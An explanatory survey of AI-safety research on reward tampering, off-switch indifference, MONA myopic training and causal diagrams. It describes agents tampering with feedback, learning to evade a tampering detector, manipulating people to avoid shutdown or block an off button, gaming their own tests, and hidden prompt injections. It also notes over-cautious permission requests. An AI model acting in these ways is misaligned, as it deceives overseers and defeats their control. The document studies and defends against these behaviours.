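### Protecting the inputs

These remedies don't stop an agent from sticking pictures on its camera. In principle, a reward function based on the agent's whole history could reward only the exact moves that complete the task. In the camera grid, those moves are one step up, then steps to the right, then a stop. This changes what is rewarded without removing any arrow from the diagram, and a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly.

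A more practical idea, which Everitt and colleagues credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has just stuck a picture of a diamond on its camera has no reason to believe a diamond is in front of it. Observations still influence the reward through the agent's beliefs, but a false observation earns reward only if the agent believes it.

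A reward function that depends on the agent's beliefs must be able to interpret them. One predictive model might store 90% confidence in state 1 over state 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. Switching models would then reverse what earns reward, so an agent that takes later changes into account gains by keeping its current model. If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent may also earn reward by adopting those beliefs. If nothing the agent can observe reveals whether it has done the task, its beliefs won't contain that information either.

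### When learning a reward becomes choosing one

Many systems learn their reward function from people while acting on it, so they may be able to influence what they learn. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues give the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker is easier, so that goal is worth 10 to the child, while the goal of becoming a doctor is worth 1.

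| What the parents would answer | Effect of choosing which parent to ask | Kind of learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to give either answer, independently | May change the answer, but in no direction the child can predict | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows it | Decides the answer | Riggable |

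A learning process $\rho$ gives a probability for each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments $\mu$ so that

$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu, \eta)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

Under the stronger condition, the history matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The weaker condition, unriggability, requires only that the expected reward function be the same whatever policy the agent follows. Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for the weaker condition, but both their learning remedies meet the stronger one.

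An agent with a riggable process may choose an action that scores worse under every goal it could end up with. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever goal results. The child still asks her, because her answer, banker, is then worth 9, while the father's answer, doctor, would be worth 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under either goal, with 10 instead of 9 for banker and 1 instead of 0 for doctor.

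Unriggable learning can go wrong too. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white, with a reward if white wins, or as black, with a reward if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward still has a 50% chance of being chosen, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

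Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same optimal behaviour, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. So even an uninfluenceable process can lead an agent to lose on purpose. Suppose the swap also turned the coin over, as the action reversed the user's mood in the flip model. The environment then determines in advance which colour must win, and the swap changes only the side the agent plays. The observations are all as likely as before, and the best plan is still to swap and lose. No experiment can check whether the agent has manipulated its reward or only its position in the game, because the answer depends on a counterfactual.

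### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tried to stop an action from influencing the feedback on that same action. A supervisor gives each possible action an approval score that takes its long-term effects into account, so the agent needs to maximise only the immediate score. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one, $a$, and asks for the score of the other, $k$. It then updates its policy using only the score of $k$.

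Suppose that performing $a$ tampers with the feedback and adds an amount $c$ to whatever score arrives. If $a$ and $k$ were the same action, the tampering would raise its own score. Because they are independent, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

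Here $\delta$ is the true approval score, and $\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)$ is the direction that makes $k$ more likely in state $s$. These directions cancel out when averaged over the policy's own choices, so the last term is zero and the tampering doesn't change the average update.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise their own scores in particular. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that being persuaded by assistants is good.

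The method was tested in a three-dimensional game about collecting apples. The game stored the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push around. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received was ever more than 10 away from the true value.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
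| Ordinary reward, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that bypasses the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate when trained with a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy directly. Most of the improvement over ordinary reward came from short-horizon training with approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. Without decoupling, agents moved the blocks when they came across them but didn't seek them out.

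Penalizing an agent when a detector flags tampering can teach it to evade the detector. The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it, but an agent trained against it learned to tamper undetected in 46% of episodes.

Most of these figures are averages of only two training runs. The approval scores came from a network trained on the true reward, so the experiment did not show whether people could give scores that good, especially for actions they never see the agent perform.

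### Indifference to an off switch

An agent that earns reward by working usually earns less if someone switches it off. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe the situation with one path, in a type of model that Carey's thesis calls a shutdown game:

$$D_1 \to H \to D_2 \to S \to U.$$

$D_1$ is the agent's early behaviour, and $H$ is the person's instruction, where 0 means "shut down" and 1 means "carry on". $D_2$ is the agent's response. $S$ is 0 if the agent and any agents it has created really shut down. $U$ is the person's utility, which may differ from the agent's reward.

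Two older designs remove the arrow from $D_1$ to $H$, so the agent has no incentive to influence the instruction. Utility indifference compensates the agent for being told to shut down, by exactly enough that it expects to do equally well either way. The agent then plans its early behaviour as though no such instruction could arrive. Causal indifference, which Carey and Everitt credit to Taylor, is a special case of a path-specific objective. It forces the instruction to each value in turn and adds the results:

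$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^N \mid do(H=1)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R^S \mid do(H=0)\big].$$

$R^N$ is the reward for the normal task, and $R^S$ is a penalty for failing to shut down.

Removing the incentive to disable a shutdown mechanism doesn't create an incentive to maintain it. Suppose completing the task gives a reward of 10 and maintaining the mechanism reduces that reward by 0.1. A utility-indifferent agent plans as if nobody will use the mechanism, so it skips maintenance and lets the mechanism fail. For the same reason, it may hand work to other agents that nobody can switch off. With causal indifference and a penalty of 5 for neglecting the mechanism, the agent maintains it, because maintenance scores 9.9 and neglect scores $10 - 5 = 5$.

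But causal indifference only gives the agent a reason to maintain what lies between $H$ and $S$. If $H$ is the signal that reaches the agent, the button and its cable come before $H$. The agent has no reason to repair them because its calculation sets the signal directly, whether or not the button works. If $H$ is the person's decision, the agent maintains the cable but gains nothing by telling the person what they need to know to decide well.

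Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, removes a different arrow, the one from the button to the agent's later actions. The design turns the agent's learned model of the world into a "planning world" in which pressing the button doesn't stop the agent. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one, where the button works. Because the button does nothing in the planning world, the agent has no direct incentive to prevent a press, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button.

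An indirect incentive can also remain. Holtman imagines an agent that makes paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. People in the planning world still believe the button works, so the threat is more effective if the agent first blocks their access to it. Holtman adds two automatic stops, one after a fixed time and one if the agent's expected score rises above a limit, which might stop such a plan before it starts. He doesn't claim that any of this eliminates the risk, and he recommends several independent layers of protection.

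### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt set out three conditions that together guarantee that the person doesn't lose by using the agent:

- Obedience: the agent always shuts down when told to, $P(S=0 \mid do(H=0)) = 1$.
- Vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to do better with the agent off.
- Caution: shutting down would not leave the person worse off than a neutral level of utility, $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

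Caution is required because an agent could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. The proof considers two cases. Whatever the person knows, either letting the agent continue is at least as good as shutting it down, or the person asks for shutdown and the agent complies. Therefore, $\mathbb{E}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \geq 0$.

An agent might instead try to work out what the person wants and do that, regardless of what they ask. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, correctly infers whether they would be better off without it, and shuts down only in that case. But if the user comes to care simply about being obeyed, their expected utility is −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down. The approach can also fail because the agent's model of the person is wrong. In an example with three options, expected utility is −2/3 if the agent relies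 on a wrong model and 2/3 if it lets the person report honestly and then obeys.

Indifference can make an agent obedient, but Carey and Everitt can prove that it makes the agent safe only by assuming that the person is vigilant. In their example where this assumption fails, a person would prefer shutdown half the time, but the agent can manipulate them, which sometimes stops them from asking for it. Manipulation also raises the agent's task reward when the instruction is held fixed, so the agent still has a reason to manipulate after the arrow from $D_1$ to $H$ is removed. Under either form of indifference, the agent manipulates the person, whose expected utility is then −0.25, compared with 0 if they shut it down. The loss of vigilance is a side effect, like the change of opinion caused by the absorbing post.

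Carey and Everitt propose maximising the task reward subject to all three conditions. This works by definition if any policy meets them, but vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility, and a designer who could specify that utility would have much less need of an off switch. Approximations may help. For example, AI advisers could support vigilance by debating a plan's merits in front of the person, and impact penalties could encourage caution. However, the guarantee requires vigilance with probability one, and Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short.

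The guarantee also covers only the person's overall utility. An agent that meets all three conditions could still manipulate the person into giving it more computing power while curing cancer.

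## Has the idea been made to work in training language models?

The designer of a recommender can name the few things a post might change. But a language model that writes software or operates a computer can affect its reward through files, web pages, other programs and the people who judge its work, and nobody has a causal model of all of these. The main attempt to restrict such a model's incentives is therefore much coarser, and excludes from the objective everything that an action achieves through later steps.

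Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this method "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Farquhar also led the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. A single-step hack is one bad action that earns a high reward, such as flattering a user who then gives a good rating. A multi-step hack combines two or more steps that earn a high reward only together, such as writing easy tests for a program and then writing a bad program that passes them.

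### Rewarding one step at a time

In state $s_i$, an ordinary agent looks for the action $a$ that maximises the reward for this step plus the expected rewards for all later ones:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. A MONA agent instead maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a).$$

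The first term, $r^I$, is the immediate reward. The second, $r^A$, is the overseer's approval, which estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, another model or a hand-written rule. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only by taking steps that looked useful to the overseer in advance.

This needs only a small change to an ordinary training program. The program splits each recorded run into one-step runs, adds the approval to each step's reward, and updates the agent as usual.

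Two familiar methods are similar to MONA. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, which also optimises approval one step at a time. Process supervision rewards each step of a longer task, but standard algorithms, unlike MONA, then pass later rewards back to earlier steps, so the agent learns to take steps that both look good and set up a high reward later.

### Which incentives disappear

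Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical criterion for instrumental control incentives to show what this changes. In their diagram, the action $a_i$ affects a state $s_i$, which affects the rewards for that step and the next state. Their Theorem 3.1 compares the two kinds of agent when they choose $a_i$:

- An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step $i$ to the end.
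- A MONA agent has one only on the present step's state, $s_i$, and its two rewards, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$.

For the ordinary agent, there is a path from the action to every later reward:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

The same path exists in the MONA agent's environment, but $r_j$ is no longer one of the utilities for the choice of $a_i$, and no utility lies further along the path. The criterion therefore rules out an incentive on anything after step $i$. Saying that the agent "has" the remaining incentives is slightly too strong, because a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

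The proof relies on there being no arrow from later states to the approval. Suppose the overseer waited to see what happened and only then scored the action. The diagram would then contain the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to r_i^A,$$

and the agent could again gain by bringing about a later state that looked good. Approval may therefore depend on a prediction of the consequences, however much work goes into it, but not on the consequences themselves.

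The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, for instance by making a rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem rules out only an incentive to act now in ways that make it easier to mislead the overseer later.

### Writing tests for its own code

The most complete experiment with a language model used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, on short programming problems. The model first read a problem and wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, which the computer ran against those tests.

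A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests. A test earned 1 if its input was valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The average test score counted for a tenth as much as the program's reward. The reward did not depend on whether the tests covered the problem well.

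Farquhar and colleagues started from a public collection of Python exercises, removed ambiguous ones and had a larger model write more exercises. This gave them 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with ten to twenty reliable tests that the agent never saw. Gemini was already good at these problems, so they told it in the prompts that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for improvement. They think this may have affected what the model explored and learned.

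The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced the choice of tests, whereas in MONA each step's reward reinforced only that step.

Both methods improved the programs for the first 300 to 400 training steps. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Leaving out the sort made the ordinary agent's program eight characters shorter, which raised its reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent moved on to programs that returned a constant. It ended with a higher measured reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on the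 hidden tests.

The result also shows that rewarding individual steps isn't enough to prevent multi-step hacking, because the ordinary agent received the same step-by-step rewards.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether MONA teaches a model to write good tests. Ten copies of one correct test earn the same first-step score as ten varied ones, so the MONA agent had no incentive to cover the problem well. Easy tests may even have had a slight advantage, because their answers are easier to get right. The tests were mostly correct but rather narrow before training began, and MONA removed the pressure to make them worse. If the model had started out writing trivial tests, the same rewards might not have changed that.

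In a second language-model task, Farquhar and colleagues trained agents to decide on loan applications, with five training runs for each method. The ordinary agents used applicants' nationality despite a monitor meant to prevent this. The MONA agents didn't, and they scored about 0.4, the highest score possible without using nationality.

### Blocking the camera

The language-model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a four-by-four grid to study longer plans. An agent pushes boxes into a hole in one corner. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for every step, and a run lasts at most 50 steps. A camera pointed along the bottom row towards the hole ends the run when it detects a box going in.

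The designers want exactly one box in the hole. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole. The reward for the second box makes up for 100 steps, so the detour always increases the agent's total reward if there is time for it. To judge the agents, Farquhar and colleagues wrote an ideal reward that gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box.

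The approval for each situation was the return that a policy optimal under the ideal reward would go on to earn, sometimes with random noise added. An agent that optimised one step ahead, as in MONA, pushed in a single box. Agents that optimised further ahead were more likely to block the camera.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural networks, training ten with each method. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data they released. Ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of runs and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA.

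MONA might have worked here only because its agents never discovered the trick. To check this, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. The network stopped blocking it and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. They plotted the best of three attempts, but all three had similar results. This is good evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains from the trick, not just what it happens to try.

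Larger boards made both behaviours harder to learn but didn't change the overall pattern. Another version had four partly transparent boxes, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The agent could safely optimise further ahead when the trick required more boxes. A designer could use this to choose a horizon, but would have to guess the length of the shortest hack.

### Where the approval comes from

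The overseer in the grid experiment had a large advantage, because its approval came from a reward that already penalised the second box. A designer who had that reward could have trained an ordinary agent on it directly. It therefore matters how well MONA works when the overseer knows less.

Random errors in the approval did fairly little harm. As Farquhar and colleagues added noise, agents that looked only one step ahead failed more often. But even with a lot of noise, agents did well without hacking at some longer horizon. Agents with no approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval.

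Systematic errors are a bigger danger. Let $V_\pi(s')$ be the return that a policy $\pi$ would earn from the next state $s'$. If the approval equals the expected value of $V_\pi(s')$, the MONA objective becomes

$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(s')\big] = Q_\pi(s,a),$$

which is the return from taking action $a$ and then following $\pi$. Choosing the best action by this measure in every state gives a policy at least as good as $\pi$, by a standard result called the policy improvement theorem. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that MONA can do better than an agent that copies an expert, and that it finds an optimal policy if $\pi$ is already optimal.

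But "optimal" here means optimal under the reward as written. In the camera grid, the optimal policy blocks the camera, so approval based on that policy would teach a MONA agent to block it too. An overseer that predicts reward accurately can therefore teach a hack if it doesn't check how the agent gets the reward.

One experiment on the loan task used approval that depends on outcomes. After the agent's first step, a frozen model finished the task, and the score for its decision became the approval for that step. Like decoupled approval, this stops the agent from cooperating with its own later actions. But the agent could still gain by steering the frozen model, and the hack returned, so that changing an applicant's nationality again changed the decision.

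Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of producing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer decides on its approval | Main drawback |
| --- | --- |
| It predicts how it would finish the task itself after this step | It rejects good plans that it couldn't carry out |
| It predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | It misses benefits that it can't foresee |
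| It relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and report only the high reward |
| It finishes the task itself and uses the result | The agent may steer it into completing a hack |
| It lets the agent finish in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
| It lets the agent finish in the real environment | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

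They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and the main experiments used it.

Heath began to test an overseer that has to learn from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely a move was to belong to the intended behaviour or to hacking, and the difference between their estimates became the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its average true return was −0.363, not far from the −0.5 it would get by wandering for all 50 steps.

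That run provides little evidence about safety, because an agent that hardly ever gets a box into the hole has few chances to hack. It lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. More training might have produced either good behaviour or hacking. Heath confirmed the original neural-network result from the released data, without repeating the full training, so the work isn't yet an independent replication of MONA with neural networks.

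### How MONA differs from a path-specific objective

Both designs leave some of the agent's influence out of its objective. A path-specific objective leaves out influence through particular variables at every time step, while MONA leaves out influence through later time steps, regardless of which variables carry it.

Suppose the recommender posts on two days with the original click rates, but the stirring post changes the user's opinion only after that day's click. An ordinary recommender shows the stirring post first and the calm post second, because this earns 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 expected clicks, while showing the calm post twice earns 1.0. A MONA recommender whose reward includes no approval shows the calm post on the first day, because it earns 0.5 expected clicks that day and the stirring post earns 0.4.

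The designer didn't have to list opinions as a protected variable, choose a default post, or estimate what a user would have done with an opinion they don't have. MONA therefore avoids the recanting witness problem. A hack that works through something nobody thought of also loses its reward if it needs more than one step.

In the original example, however, the opinion changes before the click, in the same step. The stirring post then earns 0.7 immediately and the calm post 0.5, so a MONA recommender shows the stirring post unless the overseer's approval is more than 0.2 higher for the calm one. A path-specific recommender shows the calm post in both versions.

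MONA also removes influence that the designer may want. If calm posts made users more loyal over several months, a path-specific recommender could learn this and be rewarded for it. A MONA recommender would learn to build loyalty this way only if the overseer expected it to work. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its most admired moves looked like a mistake to experts at the time, so an overseer is unlikely to have approved it in advance. The researchers accept this loss because, when the reward may be wrong, nobody can tell whether a plan they don't understand is brilliant or harmful.

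Finally, MONA replaces the hardest judgement in a path-specific objective with another difficult one. Instead of an estimate of how the protected variable would have developed by default, it needs an overseer who can say whether a step is a good idea without seeing how it turns out. For a recommender, Heath considers a short horizon a natural fit but expects difficulty in building an approval signal that reflects what users value.

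### What MONA can't prevent

The most obvious gap in MONA is that it doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. The penalty for long code, not MONA, discourages this. A designer can reduce the problem by making each step short enough to check. But a more capable agent can do more harm in one step, and Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

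A designer can also let the agent optimise a few steps ahead and use approval for everything after that. A longer horizon usually gives better performance and more hacking, but not always. Farquhar and colleagues give a small environment where an agent that optimises one step ahead scores 91 and one that optimises two steps ahead scores −91. An agent with a short horizon might also stumble on the first half of a hack because that half happens to be rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues therefore can't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hacks, but they think an agent is much less likely to find a dangerous one by accident than by searching for it.

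Like the CoinRun agent, a MONA agent might learn a goal other than the one it was rewarded for, and then plan towards it over many steps. The writer Richard Ngo raised a similar objection to short-horizon training in 2020. Theorem 3.1 doesn't rule out this possibility, because it covers only agents that maximise the objective they were given.

The experiments are narrow. Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tasks to reward hacking, so the results don't show how much MONA would reduce performance on ordinary work. They also tried a fourth task, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach the agents to divide the wins between them. The agents explored such deals but never settled on one, and ended up bidding much as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

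For the systems of 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended trying better monitoring before MONA. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable, because training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor. Since the OpenAI incidents of July 2026, researchers no longer have to set up multi-step tampering on purpose to see it. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists MONA among the remedies for deception by agents, and attributes such problems partly to training that rewards only the final result and leaves the steps in between unconstrained.

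In practice, a developer who can't see any hacking has little reason to accept weaker performance to prevent it. The benefit might still be measurable. If an ordinary agent had learned to leave out error checks, for example, its code would cause more faults after release than a MONA agent's, and the developer could notice that without knowing the reason. But someone would have to train both agents to find out, and the first attempt at writing good approvals would probably go badly.

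### Drawing a diagram before acting

Researchers have also used causal diagrams to influence a language model's decisions without changing its training. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask an agent to build a causal influence diagram of its task before it starts, by calling functions that add decisions, utilities and other nodes. A program checks the diagram for errors such as loops. The utilities include safety concerns like "Privacy Violation" as well as success at the task. A written version of the diagram then goes into the agent's instructions, and the agent can revise the diagram after each action.

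In one example, a user asked an agent based on GPT-4o to share their latest message, which contained a verification code. The agent recognised the risk and asked for consent when it was given a diagram. When it was given a standard safety prompt instead, it noted that it shouldn't share sensitive information but shared the message anyway.

Hahm and colleagues tested the method on three benchmarks. These are the results for GPT-4o:

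| Benchmark | Risky cases | Refused with a diagram | Gain over a safety prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operating a phone | 35 | 80.0% | 54 points |
| Running code | 4,050 | 46.9% | 16 points |
| Openly harmful requests | 176 | 86.9% | 13 points |

On the code benchmark, harmful code still ran successfully in 41.8% of cases. The agents also became less useful on some harmless tasks, sometimes because they asked permission before reading a text message.

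Revising the diagram mattered most when risks appeared partway through a task. When the phone agent kept its first diagram throughout, it refused only 37.1% of risky tasks. The diagrams also helped against malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted seven of ten such attacks with diagrams, compared with one without them. But with diagrams, Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one and Qwen2.5 three, and both sometimes added the attacker's instructions to the diagram.

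Each action cost about three times as much as with the simpler prompts, so some of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning rather than its causal form. A comparison with ordinary written notes of the same length would help separate these effects.

This method changes how an agent reasons, but not which effects earn it reward. The diagram is the model's own description of its task, and the model can ignore it. If earlier training taught the model to gain reward by manipulating people, adding an arrow for that influence does not remove the incentive.

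### Making the reward more accurate

Other researchers apply causal ideas to the reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Developers then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual assumption is that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

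$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a curve that turns any number into a probability.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat preference learning as a problem of predicting what a person would choose if one feature of an answer were changed. The data may not show which feature a person's choice depended on. Earlier work dealt mainly with reward models that favour long answers or certain formatting, but the effects of two features that people care about can be just as hard to separate.

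To measure the effect, the researchers built datasets in which an answer's true score was a quarter of its rating for truthfulness plus three quarters of its rating for following instructions. They varied how strongly the two ratings were correlated in the training data, then tested the reward models on two sets of new answers. The first set had the same correlation as the training data. In the second, answers rated higher for truthfulness tended to be rated lower for following instructions.

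| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would give 50%. The problem barely shows in the first test, where accuracy falls by less than two points from top to bottom. The correlation is 0.63 in the original public dataset, so ordinary data already carries much of this risk.

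Confounding causes another error when the same people write the prompts and judge the answers. Medical experts, for instance, ask more technical questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model may learn to reward jargon in answers to technical questions, whoever is asking.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this with two groups of simulated users, one judging answers on helpfulness and the other on harmlessness. They varied how often each group wrote its own typical kind of prompt, and compared three reward models. The simplest received the user's aim as an extra input. The second processed the text without that input, then scored it separately for each group. The third added an opposing network trained to predict the user's aim from the model's internal summary of the text, while the model was trained to make that prediction difficult.

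The second model did better than the first on prompts typical of the other group, and the third did better still. But when each group wrote only its own kind of prompt, all three scored below 55% on the other kind. The data then had the same lack of overlap that prevents a designer from estimating the click rate for a stirring post when every reader's opinion changes. Better architecture couldn't supply the missing cases, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data deliberately, for example by assigning prompts to people at random. They also gave their models each user's aim, which a real developer usually doesn't know.

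Such methods make the reward more accurate, but they don't restrict how the agent may earn it. A reward model that predicted clicks perfectly would still give the stirring post 0.7 and the calm post 0.5, and a recommender trained on it would keep changing people's opinions.

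## Where does the diagram come from, and what if it is wrong?

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to change people's opinions in the designer's causal diagram. Whether it also removes that incentive in the world depends on how accurate the diagram is. The designer has to choose the variables, decide how finely to divide them and draw the arrows, then choose which variables to protect and what default to compare the agent's actions with. A mistake in any of these choices can invalidate the guarantee, and sometimes the data won't reveal the mistake.

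### Choosing the variables

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives advice on choosing variables. Each variable should stand for something the agent can act through or something people value for its own sake. It should be clear how to measure the variable and how to set it. Its values should cover every case without overlapping, and no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another.

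A user's opinion meets these requirements only in part. A survey can measure it, but a designer can change it only indirectly, by showing the user something. A sound argument and a frightening picture might lead to the same survey answer but different clicks. In that case, "the click rate with a changed opinion" has no single value, because it depends on how the opinion was changed.

Leaving a variable out of the diagram can also make another one look like the goal. Kenton and colleagues point out that when the real utility is missing, the variables that influence it take its place. If a company trains its recommender on advertising revenue but the diagram stops at clicks, clicks appear to be the recommender's final goal.

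### Losing an arrow and splitting a node

A small graph in Carey's thesis shows how much can depend on one arrow. The agent chooses $D$, which is 0 or 1. $W$ copies $D$, and the utility is $U = W + D$. Choosing 1 gives a utility of 2, but it would give only 1 if $W$ had the value it takes when $D$ is 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $W$.

If the designer leaves out the arrow from $W$ to $U$ and writes $U = 2D$, each choice gives the same utility as before, but $W$ no longer affects the utility, so the incentive disappears. The designer could not find this mistake just by watching the agent. They would have to force $W$ to 0 while the agent chose 1, and see the utility fall from 2 to 1.

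Splitting a node can also change the conclusion. Suppose $W$ stands for a user's views, which consist of their politics, $P$, and their trust in the site, $T$. Posts affect only $P$, and clicks depend only on $T$.

| Diagram | Arrows | Does it admit an incentive on the user's views? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One node for views | $D \to U$, $D \to W$, $W \to U$ | Yes |
| One node, with an arrow missing | $D \to U$, $D \to W$ | No |
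| Separate nodes for politics and trust | $D \to U$, $D \to P$, $T \to U$ | No |

The diagram with separate nodes correctly rules out the incentive that appears in the diagram with a single node. Merging nodes never removes a path, so a coarse diagram that includes every real arrow can show incentives that don't exist but won't leave out any that do. A designer who can rule out an incentive in a coarse diagram therefore doesn't need to divide the variables further.

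Dividing the agent into components is riskier because an incentive can disappear from the diagram when only one component counts as the agent, as with the Q-learning system. In an actor-critic system, the actor component takes the action that the critic component scores most highly. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. It shows no incentive to influence the environment's state or the reward, although the whole system learns to influence both. A coarser diagram containing only the action, the state and the reward does show the incentive.

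### Finding the arrows by experiment

To find the arrows, Kenton and colleagues hold all but two variables fixed, change one of those two, and check whether the other responds. Doing this for every pair, at every setting of the other variables, gives the correct graph. With ten yes-or-no variables, this can require 5,120 different interventions, each repeated often enough to estimate a probability, although more efficient methods exist.

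Similar experiments can show which parts of a system are agents. Kenton and colleagues count as an agent any system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They give every variable $V$ a second node, $\tilde V$, called its mechanism, which sets how $V$ depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy.

In one example, a mouse on ice can step left or right. It slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so stepping right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left, a mouse with time to learn this would step left, so the diagram has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy. The mouse would also change direction if the ice usually sent it the wrong way, but only if its position affected whether it got the cheese. This condition shows that the mouse's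 position is a means to its goal, the cheese.

Mechanisms exposed a gap in an earlier safety argument. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts. Their diagram has no path from the post through the user's later opinion, $H_2$, to the predicted clicks, so it rules out an incentive on that opinion. But if engineers fit the model to past clicks, the way people react to posts affects the predictions, and the predictions affect the policy:

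$$\tilde H_2 \to \tilde U \to \tilde D.$$

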